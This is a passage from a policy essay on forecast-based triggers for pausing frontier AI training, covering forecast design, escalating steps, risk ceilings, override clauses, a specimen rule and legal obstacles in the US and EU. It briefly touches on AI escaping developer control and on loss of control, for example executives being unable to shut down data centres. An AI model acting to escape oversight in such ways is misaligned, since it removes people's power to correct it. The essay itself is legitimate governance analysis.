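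| Deadline | Within 365 days of the forecast | Whether later deaths count |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world | Whether a disaster abroad counts |
| Causal role of AI | A frontier model was a substantial cause | Whether one chatbot query by an attacker is enough |

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* adds four tests of whether a contract will work. The first is verifiability, so the paper avoids contracts on what AI has "caused". The second is stability, meaning that someone will keep publishing the same measure throughout the contract. The paper rejects anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure, which would rule out a trigger based on labs' own counts of their accidents.

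The third test is whether a trader could move the outcome. Someone with a few million dollars might be able to distort a small firm's headcount, but not national employment in a large occupation. The last test is whether the contract will attract enough attention, because a contract that nobody trades is useless even if it is well drafted.

The million-death question is hard to game, but its causal clause makes it hard to verify. Deleting the clause would be worse, because deaths from natural pandemics and wars would then count. If these had a 3% chance of killing a million people in any year, a 1% trigger would never switch off. The regulator has to keep the clause and appoint a panel to rule on it, preferably one that has already published rulings on test cases.

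Loss of control over AI is even harder to define. A definition based on a late event, such as a billion deaths, is easy to verify, but by then governments may have lost the power to intervene. The AI Futures Project prefers definitions based on earlier events, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre. It admits that these are vaguer and may be harder to agree on.

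### Combining sources

A regulator with three forecasts can act when any one of them passes the threshold, when all three do, or when the median does. Suppose each forecast has the noise described above and their errors are independent. At a true risk of 0.5%, acting on any one gives a false alarm in 22% of weeks, acting on the median in 2%, and requiring all three in 0.05%. At a true risk of 2%, acting on the median catches the danger in 98% of weeks, but requiring all three does so in only 78%. The median is the best compromise here, and one corrupted source cannot move it outside the range of the other two forecasts.

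The AI Futures Project would instead take a weighted average of several outside assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company. Fixed weights stop an official from favouring one company by giving more weight to its most lenient assessor, but a single extreme estimate can still move the average. Under either method, each source should submit its forecast before seeing the others.

### From disclosure to a pause

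A regulator has milder options than a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. It also suggests barring companies from using models less than nine months old to automate AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes thresholds for automated AI research and incentives for companies that pass one to reallocate their resources. Mehta's list includes isolating a model from networks, restricting its access to tools, and requiring audits.

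The cost-benefit formula can set a level for each step, provided it includes only the *extra* cost of that step and the *extra* risk it removes. The figures below are invented, but they add up to the $50 billion and the 50% in the original example.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra share of the risk removed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of test results and plans | $0.1 billion | 2% | 0.05% |
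| Outside audit | $0.9 billion | 3% | 0.3% |
| Shift of computing power to safety research | $9 billion | 15% | 0.6% |
| Pause | $40 billion | 30% | 1.3% |

The threshold for a pause rises from 1% to 1.3% because the milder steps have already removed some of the risk. A ladder of steps also limits the damage from a bad forecast. If the forecast is 0.7% when the true risk is 0.4%, the decision-maker orders a shift of computing power too early, which is a much smaller mistake than a needless pause.

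Each step should apply to every frontier company at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe; both figures come from an AI Futures Project example. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. The agreement now in force, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no limit on speed and no penalties. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026, and it commits them to safety controls and audits.

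### What a fixed ceiling can promise

A threshold trigger works much like a ceiling on risk, because companies may keep training only while the forecast stays below the threshold. The AI Futures Project gives 1% existential risk per company per month as an example of such a ceiling. It chose the figure by asking what the United States could achieve without losing its lead over China, not by weighing costs and benefits. It concedes that this is enormously high by the standards of aviation, where regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times that per hour.

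*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both such a ceiling and that AI development will fall no more than a year behind. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months and 75%, and sets the ceiling at about 5% a month for three companies combined.

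Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as that ceiling allows, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, this would take at least 17.2 months. The two promises allow at most 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Gan also constructs a policy that spends the first year entirely on safety research and keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Whether any policy can keep both between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

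A fixed ceiling performs poorly if safety research is less productive than assumed. At half the assumed productivity, obeying the ceiling delays development by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52 months. The ceiling can then make a catastrophe *more* likely, by about 7 and 20 percentage points respectively, because companies spend many more months operating dangerous models just below it. This increase depends on Gan's choice to rescale the danger so that the risk at full speed stays at 75%. Without rescaling, the ceiling lowers the risk at half productivity from 93.5% to 88.1%, but still delays development by more than promised.

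A monthly ceiling also does little to limit total risk. Thirty months at Gan's ceiling would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe, although the simulated policies keep the risk far lower. A yearly threshold has the same flaw, but the risk builds more slowly. A forecast that stayed at 0.9% for 20 years would never set off a 1% trigger, yet the total risk would reach about 17%. A rule can fix this by capping the running total of risk as well as the risk at any one time.

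Finally, a pause can come too late. Stopping training leaves existing models in use. In the scenario, most of the danger arrives in the last three months. If safety research continues at its usual level, an extra month of pause lowers total risk until about month 16 of the 18. After that, the existing model is so dangerous that using it for another month adds more risk than the research removes. A late trigger would therefore have to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

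These numbers follow from one group's judgments and are not estimates of real risk. Whatever the true numbers are, a legislature can limit the risk or set the length of the pause, but it can't guarantee both without knowing how well safety research works.

Regulators can change a limit as they learn. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who faces a company that has private information and cares less than she does about harm to others. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how fast the technology may scale up, adjusted as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out what she would do if she ran the technology herself. The theorem supports revising a limit, but she still needs estimates of benefits and harms to choose one.

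### Release, expiry and override

If a pause starts and ends at the same level, noise can switch it on and off. With a true risk of exactly 1% and a threshold of 1%, each four-week average is equally likely to fall on either side, so companies would stop or restart about six times a year. If the pause ends only when the average falls below 0.5%, each average has about a 0.3% chance of ending it through noise alone.

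The release forecast must estimate the risk *if training resumes*, as in Abaluck's scheme, because the pause itself lowers the current risk. That forecast may never fall, so the rule also needs a time limit, so that someone has to decide whether the pause is still doing any good. Foreign competition is another reason for a limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

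Thresholds go out of date as costs, defences and AI capabilities change. Mehta recommends reviewing them at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) polled 166 experts and found general agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

An official may also need to stop a trigger that has plainly misfired, as Red Cross staff can when a cyclone turns away. Mehta borrows "guided discretion" from banking, where supervisors must respond publicly to a standard indicator but still make the final decision. The AI Futures Project warns that companies will press assessors to call their systems safe, and that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A short override that applies to every company and comes with published reasons would limit both abuses.

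### A specimen rule

The rule below is an illustration that nobody has proposed or adopted. Its levels come from the invented costs above. It uses no market price directly, because the price would reflect traders' expectations of the pause and refunds would distort a conditional market.

| Clause | Weakness it answers |
|---|---|
| **1. Question.** What is the chance that, if the regulator orders no pause and companies follow their filed plans, a frontier AI model will be a substantial cause of an incident that kills at least 1 million people anywhere within 365 days? A standing panel with published test rulings decides. | Vague wording, and forecasts that already assume a pause |
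| **2. Source.** Each week the operator takes the median of three forecasts, made separately by a panel of superforecasters, a panel of AI specialists, and AI evaluators built on several companies' models. | One biased or corrupted source |
| **3. Reading.** The operator averages the log-odds of the last four weekly medians. | Random noise, and brief dips that restart a count |
| **4. Actions.** Companies always disclose test results and plans. An audit starts at 0.3%, a shift of computing power to safety research at 0.6%, and a pause in training at 1.3%. | An all-or-nothing response to an imprecise forecast |
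| **5. Emergency.** A single weekly median above 5% starts the pause at once. | The delay caused by averaging |
| **6. Coverage.** Every action binds all companies that train frontier models. During a pause, the regulator may also restrict models already in use. | Rivals that keep racing, and danger from existing models |
| **7. Budget.** If the weekly medians, each divided by 52, add up to more than 3% over five years, the next stronger action applies. | Risk that accumulates just below a threshold |
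| **8. Release.** The pause ends when the four-week average for the risk of resuming has stayed below 0.6% for eight weeks. The audit and the shift of computing power continue until the regulator has reviewed the restart. | Repeated stops and starts, and a pause that ends because it is working |
| **9. Expiry.** A pause lapses after 180 days unless the regulator publishes reasons for renewing it. | A forecast that never falls |
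| **10. Override.** A named minister may suspend an action once, for 14 days, for all companies alike and with published reasons. | Obvious misfires, and favouritism |
| **11. Review.** Each year the legislature updates the costs and levels with advice from outside experts, and an emergency procedure can revise the question sooner. The whole rule lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it. | Thresholds that have gone out of date |

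## Should a government bind itself to such a rule?

The specimen rule lets a minister suspend a pause in AI training for 14 days. A stricter version would let nobody suspend the pause, and a weaker one would only require the regulator to publish a response when the forecast rose. The choice depends on whether officials would make worse mistakes if they were free to ignore a forecast than if they had to follow it.

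### The case for automation

Supporters of automation expect officials to act too late. A minister who orders a pause causes visible losses, such as stalled projects and falling share prices, but nobody sees a disaster that the pause prevented. If she waits, the disaster may never happen, or it may happen after she has left office. An automatic pause can start without any official having to take the blame for ordering it.

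They also expect companies to lobby hardest just before a decision. If a legislature sets the level years earlier, nobody yet knows which companies a pause will hurt most. Companies can lobby over the level too, but people who want a stricter one have time to respond.

A published rule also tells companies what to expect. US export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026; the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the models returned the next day (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public knew few facts about the decision, and called on Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. A forecast trigger would at least have shown companies the latest forecast and the level at which the government would act. But it would protect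 them from surprise only if it also barred the government from ordering halts below that level, and then the government could not act on evidence that the forecasters had missed.

Economists have a more general argument for rules. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott describe a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, and it does. AI companies would likewise have less reason to prepare for a pause if they expected a government to back down once banks and hospitals depended on the newest models. A rule they believed in would change their plans before any forecast reached the trigger level.

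### Who answers for a pause

If an automatic pause costs $50 billion and the danger turns out to have been small, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. The regulator can say she had no choice, the forecasters can say they only supplied a probability, and many of the legislators who passed the rule may have left office. Supporters reply that the legislature remains responsible because it can change the rule, and that the June episode shows that giving officials discretion does little to guarantee accountability. This reply is good for a rule that lapses after three years, because sitting legislators have to vote to renew it, but weaker for a permanent rule.

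Betting also puts pressure on the people who establish the facts. Goodell Ugalde's *How Markets Price Reality* describes how Emanuel Fabian, an Israeli journalist, reported a missile strike near Jerusalem. His article turned out to decide a Polymarket bet worth more than $23 million. Traders pressed him to write that only fragments had landed, and threatened him when he refused. Investigators who had to rule on whether AI caused a disaster could face similar threats. Goodell Ugalde wants regulators to treat such intimidation as market abuse. If a government used a panel instead of a market, there would be no bettors to make these threats.

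### Money, values and missing evidence

Unlike voters in an election, traders in a market have more influence if they bet more money. If 10,000 people each bet $100 that a disaster will happen and one fund bets $19 million that it will not, the "yes" side has put up a twentieth of the money. In Manski's model, adapted to unequal stakes, the price is 5 cents. If the fund bet $9 million instead, the price would be 10 cents.

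Hanson answers that voters would still choose the goals, and that any fund getting the facts wrong will lose its money. With a disaster contract, that loss may never happen, and many of the richest traders may own shares in AI companies.

Evidence from existing exchanges is mixed. The commentator Hanania, a former enthusiast, cites a Wall Street Journal analysis in which the top 0.1% of Polymarket traders made 67% of the profits. That could mean a few skilled people correct everyone else's mistakes, or that insiders and fast trading programs take money from gamblers. A reader replying to Hanania disputes that programs dominate. Goodell Ugalde cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US presidential election, with about $2.4 billion in trades. The study found that prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and that opportunities to profit from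 the gaps grew as election day approached. A trigger could therefore fire on one exchange's price and not on another's. Unlike a market, a panel gives each member's forecast the same weight, regardless of wealth.

Another objection is that a number such as 5% looks like a scientific finding but is a judgement about how much danger people should accept. The threshold for the same $50 billion pause can vary several hundredfold depending on whose lives the legislature counts and how it values them. Defenders of rules answer that a minister who decides case by case makes the same judgement without stating it. They are right, and a published number is easier to criticise. But the public can debate the values behind the number only if the legislature publishes those too, including its figures for the cost of a pause and the loss from a disaster.

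The last objection is that a rule cannot account for anything its drafters left out. A forecast of deaths within a year does not show whether China is about to agree to a joint pause, or whether a hospital system would fail if a company withdrew a model. This problem is smaller for a forecast trigger than for a capability trigger because forecasters can use any evidence that bears on their question, but it remains because they cannot change the question.

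An override would let a minister use the missing evidence, but it would also expose the minister to lobbying. Suppose the forecast crosses the pause level ten times, and a pause is justified in six of those cases. On the earlier figures, a pause gains a net $50 billion when the true risk is 2% and loses a net $25 billion when it is 0.5%.

| Who decides | Justified pauses | Needless pauses | Net gain |
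|---|---|---|---|
| The rule alone | 6 | 4 | $200 billion |
| A minister who cancels three needless pauses and one justified one | 5 | 1 | $225 billion |
| A minister who cancels three needless pauses and two justified ones | 4 | 1 | $175 billion |

One extra mistake under pressure would make the minister worse than the rule. The figures are invented, but a legislature would need to know how often its officials make such mistakes before giving them an override. The 14-day limit in the specimen rule is a compromise, since a wrong cancellation would delay a justified pause by two weeks instead of preventing it.

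### Would the commitment hold?

A legislature can repeal a trigger on the day it fires. If a pause would cost companies $50 billion, raising the chance of repeal by ten percentage points is worth $5 billion to them. A binding rule may therefore only move the lobbying from the minister's office to the legislature.

The United States adopted a forecast trigger in 1985, when the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings law set falling targets for the federal deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts if the forecast deficit exceeded the target by too much. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism because an official whom Congress could remove had the final say over the cuts. Congress repaired the mechanism in 1987, but also moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. In 1990, facing very large cuts, Congress replaced the targets with other limits.

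A formula for doctors' fees had a similar history. A 1997 law required Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, to cut the fees if spending grew faster than a target. A cut took effect in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws to stop later cuts and repealed the formula in 2015.

Both rules imposed heavy losses on organised groups, as an AI pause would. They also had to take effect repeatedly, whereas a pause might need to last only a few months. A government can slow repeal by putting the trigger in a statute instead of an agency's regulations, because the agency cannot then drop it alone. If the trigger were in a treaty, abandoning it would also harm relations with the other signatories. The World Bank's pandemic bonds were more secure because investors had already handed over the money, so nobody had to vote for the payout. No similar device exists for a pause, though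 AI companies could pay a deposit that they would forfeit if they kept training.

Doubt about the commitment also affects the forecast. If traders think Congress will probably repeal the trigger, they expect less protection from it, and the price of a disaster contract rises. A regulator could mistake that increase for new evidence about AI.

### A cap that a regulator would want to keep

A second advantage of the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend is that a regulator would keep it even if nothing forced her to. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it cannot scale back down. Both the company and the regulator learn from the technology's use and from the passage of time. The regulator may use taxes, subsidies, or fixed or adjustable caps.

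A policy is *time-consistent* if the regulator never has reason to replace it, meaning that no new policy would, at any later point, do at least as well against every possible kind of company and better against some. A policy can fail this test if, for example, a company holds back or rushes ahead to influence what the regulator does next, or if the regulator learns that a danger she guarded against is no longer possible.

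Koh and Sanguanmoo prove, for a finite number of technology levels, that only the cap is time-consistent among the policies with the best worst-case outcome. They show that any such policy must impose the same cap and let the company reach it without a penalty, so the only alternatives are policies that also reward the company for moving closer to the cap. But if even a company that worries less than society chooses to stop early, it has probably learned something bad. The regulator would then rather let it stop, so she would withdraw the reward and abandon the policy.

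The cap lasts because it always matches the regulator's own preferred limit. Suppose each step of scaling brings $10 billion if the technology is safe and costs $90 billion if it is not. Leaving aside what she might learn from the step, she would allow it only while the chance of harm was below 10%. A forecast could supply that probability, and the cap would tighten as the probability rose. A level fixed by law for many years would stop matching her preferred limit as soon as she learned that it was wrong.

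However, the model assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society at every date. She faces no elections or lobbyists, which are the main reasons for binding a real regulator. The model also has only one company and no foreign rivals, and the regulator can see how far the company has scaled up and can impose an unlimited penalty. The theorem therefore does not show that a real government would keep a limit under pressure. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because people have learned a great deal from continued scaling and it has not caused significant harm.

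### What AI law allows

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a public body the powers a trigger would need. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, require companies to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are discretionary, and companies normally have a right to be heard first. A forecast could help justify an evaluation, and the Commission could promise to respond to every forecast above a set level, but an automatic withdrawal would require new legislation. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably could not stop a training run.

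In the United States, Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would leave less room for a trigger. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

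A 5% chance of a million deaths within a year amounts to 50,000 expected deaths, a thousand times the draft's figure of 50. A judge could still refuse to block the model because a danger spread over a year is not "imminent". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The threshold formula compares the cost of a pause with the loss it prevents, but the judge would be required to consider only the cost. Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws.

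The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models and would license private organisations to check companies' safety. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools it can use before a catastrophe is imminent, which is when a forecast would be most useful. The bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

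| Degree of bindingness | EU AI Act (in force) | Anthropic's draft US bill (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Possible now | Possible, as evidence in court |
| Duty to respond | Possible if the Commission adopts one | Possible if the department adopts one, but only a court could order a halt |
| Default with override | Needs new legislation | Conflicts with the need for a court order |
| Full automation | Needs new legislation and conflicts with the right to be heard | Conflicts with the need for a court order |

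Courts also limit how far governments may hand decisions to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telecoms subsidy that relies on a private company's forecasts. Every quarter the company estimates the cost of the subsidy, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set a charge on telecoms firms. If the commission does nothing for 14 days, the figures take effect. This arrangement is close to a default with override, and the ruling suggests that an AI trigger would be safer in court if a public agency could reject the forecast. The European Court of Justice's *Meroni* ruling of 1958 allows EU bodies to delegate clearly defined tasks under supervision, but not broad discretion. A rule that stopped AI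 training based on traders' prices, with no official able to intervene, would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge.

### Whether the market itself would be legal

A market-based trigger also needs an exchange that is allowed to offer the contract. Under US law, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, may bar contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule* notes that the CFTC may add similar activities by regulation. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on how it will make these decisions.

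A contract on an accidental AI disaster might fall outside the list, but one on an AI-assisted biological attack probably would not, since such an attack would be illegal and might well be terrorism. Abaluck's main example is a biological incident, and a contract limited to accidents would miss much of the danger.

Congress may remove the CFTC's discretion. In November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, calls it the first bill on the industry to pass either chamber. The House must approve it before the session ends on 3 January, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*. The courts could have to decide whether the ban on contracts on "an individual's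 death" also covers contracts on a million deaths.

Exchanges may also withdraw a contract without being ordered to. The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reports that Polymarket removed a market on the detonation of a nuclear weapon earlier in 2026 after criticism on social media. A trigger that relied on a single exchange would need a second source in case the exchange withdrew the contract.

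The industry's largest legal dispute, over whether states may regulate sports contracts as gambling, matters less here. Appeals courts disagree on the question. Mondaq's *Dodd and Gensler Urge Supreme Court Review of Sports Event Contracts* explains that part of the dispute is whether a sports result has the "financial, economic, or commercial consequence" that federal derivatives law requires. A disaster that killed a million people plainly would have such a consequence. None of these rules applies to a panel or to AI evaluators, because nobody places a bet.

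### Do officials want forecasts?

Binding rules are most useful if officials would otherwise ignore good forecasts. In Somalia, for example, an American-funded famine warning service raised the alarm from August 2010, but most of the aid arrived after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. Checchi and Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 people died. A trigger might have released money sooner, but it would not have removed all the obstacles. The armed group al-Shabaab restricted aid in much of the south, and American counter-terrorism rules discouraged agencies from working there.

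Such cases do not show how often officials are wrong to ignore a forecast, because people remember the warnings that came true. Officials have also acted on warnings that did not come true. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. A fair test would take every forecast above a set level and compare what officials did with what happened, but no record of AI forecasts and their outcomes exists that would allow this.

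The growth of prediction markets has not created much demand from governments. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander notes that traders had put about $6 million into a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power within weeks. The price implied a 20% chance, yet news reports on the protests did not mention it. Officials may not have noticed such prices, or the difference between 20% and 40% may change few of their decisions. Alexander also suspects exchanges ask the wrong questions, since the important ones, such as whether AI will be misaligned, take years to settle or are hard to judge. Hanania thinks profit alone will not attract serious forecasters to those questions and suggests combining subsidies with academic prestige. Goodell Ugalde accepts that governments lack good forecasting tools but wants them to build public ones without betting.

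Officials can also receive a forecast and ignore their duty to respond to it. A 2003 US law requires Medicare's trustees to issue a warning if they repeatedly forecast that general taxation will soon pay for more than 45% of the programme. The president must then send Congress a bill. The trustees issued the first warning in 2007, and George W. Bush sent a bill the next year. The House suspended the procedure for considering it quickly, and Congress passed nothing in response. Barack Obama sent no bill when the trustees repeated the warning. Medicare's spending continued when Congress did nothing, whereas the cuts to doctors' fees would have taken effect. Congress had to pass a law to stop those cuts, which it did every time after 2002.
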